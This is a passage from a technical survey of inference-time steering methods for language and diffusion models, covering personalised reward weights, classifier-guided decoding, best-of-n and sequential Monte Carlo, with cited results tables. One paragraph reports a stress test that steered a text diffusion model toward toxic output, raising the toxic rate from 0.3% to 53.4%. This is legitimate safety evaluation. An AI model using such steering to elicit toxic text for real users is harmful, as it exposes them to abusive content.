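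Modelling individuals is harder than these examples suggest. In the PRISM dataset, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Lee and colleagues found that a shared reward model predicted 60.1% of PRISM choices and their own personalised model predicted 61.8%. The users had only 5.7 conversations each on average, which leaves little to learn from. On a benchmark of simulated users with very diverse tastes, the shared model scored 90.4% and the personalised model 95.3%. Four other personalised methods scored between 86.6% and 89.0%, below the shared model, so a poorly estimated profile can give worse predictions than no profile.

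Demographics are a poor substitute for a person's own choices. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model given only a user's demographics correctly predicted 53% to 54% of choices in the PRISM dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's general ability isn't enough either. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge answers for individual users, the best general-purpose model scored below 76% in every domain.

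### From choices to weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce the data each person must supply by assuming that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few scorers:

r_user(x) = w₁ · r₁(x) + w₂ · r₂(x) + …

One scorer might measure conciseness and another formality. The system learns the scorers from many users, so a new user's profile is just a list of weights on those scorers.

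Logistic regression sets the weights to the values that make the user's recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the only scorer measures conciseness, and a user compares ten pairs of answers whose scores differ by 1. If the user picks the more concise answer eight times, the best-fitting weight is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If the user picks it all ten times, the best-fitting weight is infinite, which ten choices are too few to justify. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights. For example, subtracting w²/2 from the log-likelihood reduces the infinite weight to about 1.6.

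After each choice, the system finds the pair of answers for which the user's preference is most uncertain given the current profile, and asks about that pair next. In the reported tests, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

In a small trial of the method, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices to set their profile and 15 more to test it. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The scorers came from language models playing the part of users, so the result is an encouraging sign that simulated tastes transfer to real people. A larger test on PRISM is weaker evidence because it used simulated preference labels and a language model as judge.

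Other ways of collecting the data are less demanding. *T-POP* (2025) learns a user's reward from their choices between pairs of answers during normal use and adds it to a frozen model's token scores. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) trains a small ranking model on the user's existing history, so the user doesn't have to answer any questions.

Once the weights are known, the weighted sum replaces r(x) in the tilted distribution. If the scorers are the log-probabilities of classifiers for attributes a₁, a₂ and so on, the weights become exponents:

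p(x) · p(a₁|x)^w₁ · p(a₂|x)^w₂ · …

A profile can also include thresholds, which set how much of an unwanted attribute the user accepts before any penalty applies. The weight sets how strong that penalty is.

### CLIPer

*CLIPer* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) applies this product to language models through the token reweighting described in the previous section. Its system has six preferences in three opposing pairs: elementary level or PhD level, concise or verbose, and playful or harsh. Users state which ones they want, so the system doesn't have to infer a profile.

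Su and colleagues built the training set by prompting Tulu-7B, the language model they would later steer, to answer questions in each of the six styles. They generated 16 answers per question and style and used an existing reward model to pick the best one. They then trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to predict the style from every prefix of the chosen answers. One pass through the classifier scores every possible next token for all six styles, so the extra computation is small. A classifier with a billion parameters was no more accurate.

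The experiments compared CLIPer with the unsteered model, a model with the preference written in its prompt, and fine-tuned models. For a single preference, the fine-tuned model was one trained for that preference. For combinations, it was "p-soup", which merges the weights of several such models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the reward model that had picked the training answers. The table shows how often CLIPer won, averaged over two sets of test questions.

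| Opponent | Judge | One preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | Reward model | 83.0% | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| Unsteered model | GPT-4o-mini | 83.8% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Preference in the prompt | Reward model | 53.7% | 50.6% | 52.7% |
| Preference in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 50.3% | 53.7% |
| Fine-tuned or merged models | Reward model | 75.0% | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Fine-tuned or merged models | GPT-4o-mini | 41.0% | 46.6% | 56.5% |

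With one preference, whether CLIPer beats fine-tuning depends on the judge. CLIPer wins three quarters of the comparisons under the reward model that labelled its training data, but loses most of them under GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuned models had their own advantage with GPT-4o-mini, since they learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. With three preferences, CLIPer wins under both judges, which suggests that merging weights works less well as the number of preferences grows.

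The averages also obscure CLIPer's poor result for the "harsh" style on one of the question sets. The reward model preferred CLIPer to the fine-tuned models in only 26% of those comparisons, versus 82% to 96% for five other styles.

CLIPer is barely better than prompting, and the classifier may account for little of its lead over the unsteered model. When Su and colleagues lowered the steering strength from 0.8 to 0.05, CLIPer still won about half its comparisons with prompting. At 0.05, a token that makes the wanted style ten times as likely has its weight multiplied by only 1.12, so the output should have been close to the unsteered model's and lost most of those comparisons. Most likely, CLIPer also had the preference in its prompt, although the formula doesn't show this. If so, the classifier added only a few percentage points.

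CLIPer did better in a human test. Six PhD students each compared 50 pairs of answers and judged which was more elementary, playful and concise. They chose CLIPer's answer over the one from prompting in 196 of 300 comparisons (65.3%). But individual students chose CLIPer's answer between 48% and 90% of the time, so even people given the same three criteria disagreed about which answers met them.

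Su and colleagues list several limits. The labels come from a reward model instead of people, so the classifier may have inherited that model's biases. Six explicit styles cover only a small part of what users want, and all combinations shared the same few strength settings. The method also multiplies the scores for different preferences, which assumes that the preferences are independent.

### When preferences overlap or conflict

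Multiplying two probabilities gives the probability of both events only if the events are independent, and for half-written text they often aren't. Suppose a user wants an answer that is both concise and playful, and the model is choosing between two openings.

| Opening | Base | Ends concise | Ends playful | Ends both | Product | Steered by product | Steered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
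| "Well, …" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0 |
| "Imagine …" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1 |

A user wants answers that are both short and funny, and a separate classifier scores each preference. The opening "Well" leads either to a short, dry answer or to a long, funny one. "Imagine" leads to a one-line joke 40% of the time and otherwise to a long, serious explanation. Each classifier is right about its own preference, but the product of their scores favours "Well", which never leads to an answer that is both short and funny.

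Overlapping preferences get counted twice. Suppose two classifiers both measure rudeness under different names, and each gives one sentence twice the probability of another. Multiplying their probabilities gives the first sentence four times the weight of the second. This has the same effect as doubling the steering strength for rudeness, which the user never asked for.

When preferences conflict, the result depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a user wants answers to be both brief and detailed. The brevity and detail classifiers give a brief answer 0.9 and 0.1, a detailed one 0.1 and 0.9, and a middling one 0.4 and 0.4. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so the middling answer ranks first. Adding them gives 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, so it ranks last. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the best output under a sum with positive weights can't be improved on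 one objective without losing on another. The middling answer here also has this property, but no choice of weights in the sum would select it. The scores alone can't determine whether the user would be happy with a compromise.

Su and colleagues checked for such problems by measuring how the reward model's scores for different styles correlated across finished answers. The correlations were usually low, except between opposite styles, which they never combined. This is only partly reassuring, because the formula requires the styles to be independent given the text so far, and low correlation across finished answers doesn't establish that. The classifier's six probabilities must also sum to 1, which works against independence. Even an answer that is perfectly concise and perfectly playful can't score above 0.5 on both.

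An experiment with images shows how much correlated data can matter. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits and asked them for a particular digit in a particular colour. They gave the models both conditions together or combined each model's separate predictions for digit and colour, which corresponds to multiplying two classifiers' probabilities. The table shows how often the picture had both the right digit and colour.

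| Training data | Conditions given together | Conditions multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Some combinations more common than others | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some combinations missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

When a digit usually appears in one colour, the model learns that colour as part of the digit, and the separate predictions interfere with each other. Even when the data included every combination of digit and colour, multiplying the predictions reduced performance by almost 14 percentage points.

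Steering can also change things the user never mentioned. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) adjusts a text diffusion model's internal features instead of using a classifier. In its experiments, strong steering of sentiment raised one model's formality score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

### A toxicity profile for each user

In the bachelor's thesis *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Delft University of Technology), Coroi (2026) tried to infer profiles from real people's ratings in PRISM. The aim was to make a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct match how much toxic language each user tolerates in six categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The classifier Detoxify rated the 20 most probable next tokens at every step. Google's Perspective API, a separate classifier, scored the finished answers so that the steering could not succeed merely by exploiting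 Detoxify's errors.

A user's weight for a category is the average toxicity of the answers they rated, counting disliked answers more:

w = Σ (dislike × toxicity) / Σ dislike, where dislike = 1 − rating/100

If a user gives 20 out of 100 to an answer with an insult score of 0.10, and 90 to one with a score of 0.02, the weight for insults is (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02) / 0.9 ≈ 0.09. But the weight also depends on which answers the user happened to see. Someone who gave 90 to an answer scoring 0.30 and 20 to one scoring 0.20 would get a weight of 0.21, despite being more tolerant of insults. Coroi acknowledges that the weights reflect what users saw as much as how sensitive they are.

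The thesis compares three rules for applying the weights:

- *Always on.* The sampler subtracts α · Σ w · T from each candidate's log-probability, where T is Detoxify's score in each category. The strength α is 30,000, which is less extreme than it looks because the weights and scores are tiny. With a weight of 0.03 and a score of 0.001, the penalty is 0.9. But a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of 9, which amounts to a ban.
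- *Off for tolerant users.* The same penalty applies, except to users with a high average weight, whom the rule treats as tolerant. The always-on rule treats the same high weights as a sign of sensitivity.
- *Threshold.* Each user's threshold in a category is the median Detoxify score of the answers they accepted. There is no penalty below it, and above it the penalty grows with the square of log(T / threshold). A candidate at twice the threshold gets 0.48 before weighting, and one at four times the threshold gets 1.92.

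Coroi tested the rules on three samples of 200 prompts. The target for each prompt was the toxicity profile of the answer that the same user had originally accepted. The error was the average distance from that profile over the six categories.

| Rule | Prompts it could affect | Fall in error, all prompts | Fall in error, affected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 78% | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| Off for tolerant users | 70% | 19.2% | 25.8% |
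| Threshold | 13% | 14.8% | 34.1% |

The percentage improvements correspond to small absolute changes. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and the always-on rule reduced the average error from 0.0107 to 0.0085. Its improvement varied from 7% to 31% across the three samples. Quality fell slightly. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test dropped from 66.1% to between 65.4% and 65.7%, and perplexity rose from 2.05 to at most 2.24. But generation ran at about half the normal speed.

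To test whether the steering was personal, Coroi compared each user's weights with the toxicity reductions in the six categories. Coroi used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.845 among the 137 cases where the unsteered answer was noticeably toxic, but it was still 0.765 when Coroi randomly paired the reductions with other users' weights. Most of the match therefore comes from patterns that users share, since toxic answers tend to be toxic in the same few categories. The remaining difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0097) but modest.

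Steering can also lower a toxicity score by changing what the answer says about its subject. When one user asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered answer emphasised wars and terrorism, while the steered one emphasised compassion and tolerance. The identity-attack score fell from 0.28 to 0.06.

Coroi's attempt to learn the best strength for each prompt failed. The predictor was 100% accurate on its training data but only 51% to 63% accurate on new users, and steering with its predictions gave a larger error than no steering. This is probably because people in PRISM rated answers mainly for helpfulness, which makes an accepted answer a noisy measure of how much toxicity a user tolerates. The typical gap in toxicity between accepted and rejected answers was only 0.0098, about as large as the random variation between outputs. The main results show that a weight vector can influence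 which categories the sampler suppresses. They don't show that users were more satisfied, because they depend on the same noisy targets and no human judged the steered answers.

### Learning from liked and disliked images

For images, a pair of generators can take the place of a classifier. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, briefly fine-tune one copy of a diffusion model on images people liked and another on images they disliked. The original model stays frozen, and at each step the sampler adds the difference between the two copies' noise predictions to its own:

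ε̂ = ε + w · (ε_liked − ε_disliked)

The user sets the strength w. The method has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with "liked" and "disliked" in place of a prompt and an empty prompt. If the two sets of images are equally large, the difference between the "liked" and "disliked" scores estimates the gradient of the log-odds that a person would like the image. Features common to both sets largely cancel out, as they do in GeDi.

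Jiang and colleagues trained the copies on about 900,000 pairs of images, then compared steered images with images from the unsteered model, using six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts. With Stable Diffusion XL, the steered images won 70.8% of comparisons on average, while images from a model fine-tuned directly on preference pairs won 65.2%. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 68.8% and 63.8%. The two copies also improved other fine-tuned versions of the same generators without further training. Scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell, and the images looked less natural as w increased.

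Reward models, not people, scored the results, and one of them, PickScore, was trained on the same preference data as the copies. That data pooled the preferences of many users, so a user can choose how strongly to follow the pooled preferences but can't replace them with their own. Fitting the method to one person would require enough images that person liked and disliked to fine-tune both copies. Sampling is also slower because each step runs three networks instead of one.

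### Blending several preferences in images

*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) lets users set the balance between several rewards, such as how well an image matches its prompt and how attractive it is. A separate copy of the generator is fine-tuned for each reward beforehand. Each sampling step then takes a weighted average of the copies' predictions, with weights the user supplies.

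The average is an approximation. To sample from the tilted distribution exactly, a sampler has to add to the score function the gradient of

log E[exp(r(x₀) / α) | xₜ]

where x₀ is the finished image, xₜ is the current noisy one, and α is 1/λ. The logarithm and exponential prevent a weighted sum of rewards from splitting into separate terms. Cheng and colleagues replace the expression with E[r(x₀) / α | xₜ], which does split, so that each fine-tuned copy can supply one term. The two expressions nearly agree when the noisy image already determines the reward fairly well. Their bound on the error grows when α is very small, which corresponds to strong steering.

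They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with equal weights on prompt match and aesthetics.

| Method | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| Model fine-tuned for this exact balance | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one random copy per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Merged weights of the fine-tuned copies | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
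| Gradient guidance from the reward models | −0.08 | 0.14 | 121.6 |

Diffusion Blend matched the average reward of the model fine-tuned for this exact balance (0.24) and did much better than gradient guidance in less than a tenth of the time. The faster version picks one copy at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the user's weights. This works because the random choices average out over many small sampling steps. All the scores are proxy rewards from the same reward models that guided the fine-tuning.

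Diffusion Blend's speed depends on fine-tuning done in advance, and each new reward needs another fine-tuned copy of the model. It therefore suits a service with many users who weigh the same few qualities differently, while external guidance is better for a user who cares about something those rewards don't cover.

Using a single frozen model may also limit which preferences steering can satisfy. In experiments on text, *Merge and Guide* (2025) found that guiding one fixed model at many strengths reached only small clusters of the possible trade-offs between objectives. Merging fine-tuned models into a different base model for each set of preferences reached a much wider range.

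## Steering by drawing many candidates and selecting

A sampler can steer a frozen generator by drawing several candidates and using a guide's scores to choose among them. This method needs only a score for each finished output, such as the number returned by a program that counts the objects in a picture. It therefore works with the many useful guides that provide neither the differentiable score that gradient guidance needs nor the score for half-written text that token reweighting needs.

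### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n independent outputs from the base model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. If a share q of the base model's outputs is acceptable, all n draws fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of having at least one acceptable candidate is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fraction q of the model's outputs meet the requirement, the chance that 100 independent draws include at least one of them is 63% for q = 1% but only 1% for q = 0.01%. A 95% chance takes 299 draws in the first case and 29,956 in the second. The classifier must also pick the right candidate, and drawing more candidates gives it more opportunities to pick one that it overrates.

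The KL divergence from the base model grows slowly with n. To calculate it, replace each output's score with its rank u, the share of base outputs that score no higher. The ranks of base outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of this density over best-of-n outputs gives

log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] = −1/n. The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

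This formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and the guide prefers one of them. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to come up twice, as with most images and long texts.

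Beirami and colleagues also show that the guide scores a best-of-n output above a fresh base output at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Among n + 1 independent draws, each is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh one does so 1/(n + 1) of the time. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 99.

Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as probable as it was under the base model, because the output has to be among the n draws. This limits both what a good guide can achieve and the damage a bad one can do. If one base output in a thousand is a glitch that the guide scores above everything else, best-of-100 returns a glitch 9.5% of the time. In the first section's example, tilting with λ = 3 raised the share of such glitches to about 60%.

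For modest steering, best-of-n can be nearly as efficient as the tilted distribution. Drawing two of the first section's dog pictures and keeping the better one raises the average score from 0.85 to 1.28, with a KL divergence of 0.154 nats from the original distribution. The tilted distribution with the same average score has a divergence of 0.144 nats.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a finer control over steering strength. Instead of always returning the top candidate, the sampler returns candidate i with probability

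exp(λ · rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ · rⱼ)

Soft best-of-n is ordinary sampling at λ = 0 and approaches best-of-n as λ grows. Suppose two of four candidates show some dog on a lawn and score 0, one shows a corgi on a lawn and scores 1, and one shows a corgi on a beach and scores 2. Best-of-4 always returns the beach picture. Soft best-of-4 at λ = 1 returns it 61% of the time, the corgi on a lawn 22% of the time, and one of the other two 17% of the time.

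For a fixed λ, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as the number of candidates n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. (The paper's λ is the reciprocal of the λ used here.) With 100 candidates, the bound is 0.045 nats at λ = 3, but 55 nats at λ = 10, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the bound to 0.05 nats at λ = 10 would take about 110,000 candidates. Strong tilting can put most of the probability on outputs so rare that a small set of candidates is unlikely to contain one.

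### Selecting before the output is finished

Best-of-n completes every candidate, even those that go wrong early. Selecting during generation can save much of that work. Suppose a text has four sentences, and each is good half the time regardless of the others. Only one text in 16 is good throughout, so best-of-8 finds one 40% of the time. Choosing the best of eight candidates for each sentence in turn succeeds 98% of the time, and both methods generate 32 sentences.

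The advantage of selecting a text block by block seems to hold even though real sentences depend on each other. According to Beirami and colleagues, this method generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates.

Sequential Monte Carlo extends this idea to outputs that don't divide neatly into parts. It runs several partial samples, called particles, side by side:

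1. Start k particles from independent noise.
2. Run the frozen model on each particle for a number of steps.
3. Score each particle, usually by giving the guide its predicted clean image.
4. Turn the scores into weights, and draw k particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This step is called resampling.
5. Continue from the chosen particles, adding fresh noise so that copies of the same particle diverge. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are finished.

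To target the tilted distribution, the weights along a particle's path should multiply to exp(λ · r(x₀)), where x₀ is the finished output. One way to do this is to set each weight to exp(λ · (current score − previous score)), counting the score before the first round as zero, so that the intermediate scores cancel in the product. Without the subtraction, a particle that scored well early would get credit for the same quality in every round.

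The table shows a first round with four particles.

| Particle | Score | Chance per draw, λ = 1 | Expected copies, λ = 1 | Expected copies, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.58 | 2.32 | 4.00 |

At λ = 1, the four draws might produce two copies of particle 4 and one each of particles 2 and 3, while particle 1 is dropped. At λ = 10, all four draws almost certainly select particle 4. Every finished image then descends from the same starting noise, and later rounds can choose only among variations of it.

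Ancestors can also disappear by chance. If all four weights are equal, each particle still has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of getting no copies. More careful resampling schemes avoid this by keeping each particle's number of copies close to its expected value.

Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, counted how many of four starting particles still had descendants after two rounds. The average was 2.59 at a strength of 1, 1.82 at 2.5 and 1.17 at 10. Losing particles matters most to a user who wants several different pictures, but it can also hurt a user who wants only one, because the early scores used to eliminate particles are unreliable.

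### Feynman-Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential Monte Carlo to image and text diffusion models, in a method called Feynman-Kac steering. In the paper's best-known experiment, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 0.8 billion parameters, followed prompts better when steered than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion.

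The sampler took 100 steps with four particles and λ = 10, resampling every 20 steps. ImageReward, a model of human preferences, scored the predicted clean images. The weights used each particle's highest score so far, because weights based on improvement penalise a particle that reaches the maximum score early. The sampler returned the finished image with the highest score. GenEval, which was not used for guidance, then checked whether the images matched their prompts.

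| Generator | Sampling | GenEval | Seconds on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion) | One image | 0.510 | 4.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Best-of-4 | 0.617 | 15.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Feynman-Kac, 4 particles | 0.629 | 17.4 |
| SDXL (2.6 billion) | One image | 0.557 | 11.5 |
| SDXL, fine-tuned on preferences | One image | 0.581 | 11.5 |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 0.635 | 42.3 |
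| SDXL | Feynman-Kac, 4 particles | 0.649 | 43.5 |

The small steered model beat the large fine-tuned one, but best-of-4 accounts for nine-tenths of its gain. The claim that it was also faster depends on hardware. Singhal and colleagues report 9.1 seconds for the steered model on two GPUs, but on one GPU it was slower than the large model.

The GenEval scores also show that an average value of q can be misleading. If every prompt had a 51% chance of success, four draws would include a correct image 94% of the time. But best-of-4 scored only 0.617, probably because some prompts almost never succeed and because ImageReward doesn't always choose a correct image.

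Resampling helped much more when the wanted output was rare. To test how easily steering could bring out harmful behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic text. The guide classified 0.3% of unsteered texts as toxic, 3.7% with best-of-8, and 53.4% with eight particles and 50 resampling rounds. A separate classifier put these rates at 1.9%, 10.8% and 48.3%, so the increase was not just an error by the guide. Best-of-8 can make an output at most about eight times as common, but resampling can produce up to eight copies of a particle in every round, so the increases can compound.

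The images also lost variety. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average squared distance between the CLIP features of the four images fell from 0.295 without steering to 0.221 at λ = 2 and 0.106 at λ = 10. The average GenEval score of all four images rose from 0.510 without steering to 0.559 at λ = 2 and 0.578 at λ = 10. In this test, λ = 2 kept three quarters of the variety and gave about 70% of the improvement seen at λ = 10.

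### Looking ahead

Early resampling relies on the predicted clean image, which is blurred when the noise is heavy. TRAILMIX (Gourabathina et al.) makes a better preview by running each particle to the end in eight coarse steps. The guide scores this preview, the sampler discards it, and the particle continues from where it was.

To test the previews alone, they ran eight particles per GenEval prompt without resampling and ranked them after 10 of 100 steps. The top half of the ranking contained 62.2% of the eventual successes with previews and 53.7% with the usual one-step prediction. A random ranking would give 50%. By step 80, the two methods were equally good.

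TRAILMIX also adjusts λ to the prompt. In each round, it uses the smallest λ at which the weighted average score reaches a target, which is 1 for ImageReward. If the unweighted average already meets the target, λ is zero. The four particles in the table above, with scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, have an unweighted average of 0.875, so λ ≈ 0.22 is enough to reach the target. Each draw then has a 32% chance of picking the best particle, compared with almost 100% at λ = 10. With this rule, an average of 1.95 of the four starting particles still had descendants at the end.

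The next table compares TRAILMIX with other selection methods, all guided by ImageReward. Network evaluations measure the generator's computation, and guide calls measure the scoring computation. RareBench tests unusual combinations of several objects, and GPT-4o scores the results. Seed pruning is described below.

| Method | Network evaluations | Guide calls | GenEval, SD 1.4 | GenEval, SDXL | RareBench, SDXL |
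|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 200 | 1 | 0.453 | 0.540 | 55.4 |
| Best-of-4 | 800 | 4 | 0.539 | 0.630 | 62.7 |
| Best-of-8 | 1,600 | 8 | 0.563 | 0.692 | 62.7 |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 particles | 800 | 24 | 0.530 | 0.614 | 60.0 |
| Seed pruning | 800 | 14 | 0.538 | 0.652 | 63.3 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 928 | 12 | 0.563 | 0.694 | 69.0 |

TRAILMIX matched best-of-8 on GenEval with 42% fewer network evaluations and did clearly better on rare combinations. Feynman-Kac steering did slightly worse than best-of-4 in all three columns, contrary to what Singhal and colleagues reported.

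TRAILMIX's advantage depends on the settings. With two particles, it scored 0.486 on GenEval, below best-of-2 at 0.506. With 50 sampling steps instead of 100, it was no better than best-of-4 on GenEval. When Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, replaced ImageReward as the guide for Stable Diffusion 1.4, TRAILMIX scored 0.577, below best-of-8 at 0.606.

The same study also ran two gradient methods, universal guidance and FreeDoM, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They scored 0.404 and 0.382 on GenEval, both lower than the model without guidance. Both methods used CLIP as the guide instead of ImageReward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients.

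### Pruning seeds

Progressive seed pruning discards weak candidates without copying the strong ones. The seed is the starting noise, which fixes the whole image if the sampler adds no noise later. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, start with eight seeds, keep the best four after a quarter of the steps, and keep the best two after half. They finish both and return the better one. In full runs, the generator's work is

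8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4

so the method considers twice as many seeds as best-of-4 for the same number of generator steps. Scoring adds a little time. On an H200 GPU with SDXL, pruning took 13.7 seconds, best-of-4 took 12.5, and best-of-8 took 23.9.

They tested the method on GenEval prompts with ImageReward as the guide. They also asked 249 people whether the images matched the prompts, and three people judged each image. The human scores below are the shares of images that at least two of the three judges accepted.

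| Method | GenEval, SDXL | Human, SDXL | GenEval, SD 3.5 | Human, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.529 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.629 | 0.682 | 0.747 | 0.831 |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 particles | 0.627 | 0.676 | 0.742 | 0.837 |
| Seed pruning | 0.645 | 0.713 | 0.747 | 0.841 |

The human ratings are unusually good evidence that selection improved what users see, not only the guide's score. But the margins between selection methods are small. With 553 images per method, pruning leads best-of-4 by about 17 images on SDXL and Feynman-Kac steering by about two on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

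Pruning also works with samplers that add no fresh noise, which are the usual choice for flow models. Resampling needs fresh noise because the copies of a particle otherwise remain identical. Adding noise to a flow model's sampler to make resampling possible can reduce image quality.

Pruning only returns images that the base model would have made from the same seeds, so it can't do better than best-of-8 with those seeds. It works best for features that settle early, such as which objects appear and where. Guimarães and Perona expect less benefit for fine detail and aesthetic quality, which depend more on later steps.

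### Learning where to send the particles

In ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, the base model moves the particles and the guide is used only to select among them afterwards. If good outputs are rare, there may be none to select. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo changes the moves to favour states that are likely to lead to a high reward. Ideally, it uses the value function to do this, as exact token reweighting does. If the value function were exact, every particle would end with the same weight.

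In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to approximate these moves while the generator stays frozen. They run a set of particles, weight each path by its reward, train the network to make the high-weight paths more likely, and repeat. Because a single high-weight path can dominate the training, they raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, for example, weights of 1 and 100 become 1 and 10. They choose the power to keep the KL divergence between rounds within a limit, called a trust region.

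With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method scored 0.979 on ImageReward, which was also the guide, using two rounds with four particles. Best-of-8 scored 0.945, and Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles scored 0.930. On GenEval, which measures how well images follow prompts, the new method scored lowest, at 0.601, compared with 0.670 for best-of-8 and 0.630 for Feynman-Kac steering. The comparison matches the number of sampled images but does not count the compute used to train the network.

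On text, the method reduced perplexity to 29.8 with 48 samples in total, compared with 36.7 for Feynman-Kac steering with 48 particles. It also raised a grammar classifier's score from 0.393 to 0.727, but this comparison is uneven because only the method's reward, not the one for Feynman-Kac steering, included that classifier. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.831 to 0.774.

### Combining gradients with selection

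If the guide is differentiable, the sampler can use its gradient to move the particles as well as select among them. To still target the tilted distribution, the sampler must then multiply each particle's weight by the step's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the guided sampler. Otherwise the guide's effect is counted twice, once in the moves and once in the weights.

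Singhal and colleagues tested the combination on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the guide.

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.44 | 0.187 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.45 | 0.668 | 20 |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 particles | 0.54 | 0.898 | 8.1 |
| Both | 0.56 | 1.290 | 55 |

Adding gradients to selection greatly increased the guide's own score, but it took almost seven times as long as selection alone and raised GenEval by only 0.02, whereas adding selection to gradients raised GenEval from 0.45 to 0.56.

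Using gradients can also reduce the number of candidates needed. Goyal and colleagues combined gradients with repeated selection among four candidates to raise an aesthetics score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score rose to 1.60 times the unsteered model's. Selecting among 40 candidates without gradients raised it to only 1.19 times and took about five times as long. But the combined method's images were further from the unsteered model's, with a CLIP-based distance of 3.24, compared with 1.92 for selection alone. With PickScore as the guide, the combined method raised the score more than selection alone and kept the images closer to the unsteered model's.

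A third approach, *DriftLite* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the particles' movement and weights together without training a network. It is meant to avoid the bias of guidance and to keep a few particles from ending up with nearly all the weight.

### Choosing a method

The first step is to estimate q, the fraction of the base model's outputs that are acceptable, by drawing 100 outputs for a typical request and counting the acceptable ones. If none are acceptable, q is probably below 3%, because at 3% all 100 draws would fail only about 5% of the time.

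Best-of-n is a sensible default if at least one output in ten is acceptable, since 29 draws then give at least a 95% chance of producing an acceptable one. It works with any score, runs in parallel, and calls the guide only once per candidate. For image content that settles early in sampling, seed pruning makes better use of the same compute.

If q is around 1%, best-of-n is still possible when sampling is fast. At the speed of the H200 test, about 3 seconds per SDXL image, 299 draws take 16 minutes. Resampling during generation may need far fewer runs, provided the guide's scores already separate promising outputs from poor ones at that stage. To check this, one can score unfinished outputs, complete all of them, and compare the early scores with the final ones. If the early scores are little better than guesses, the options are to use lookahead previews or to resample later.

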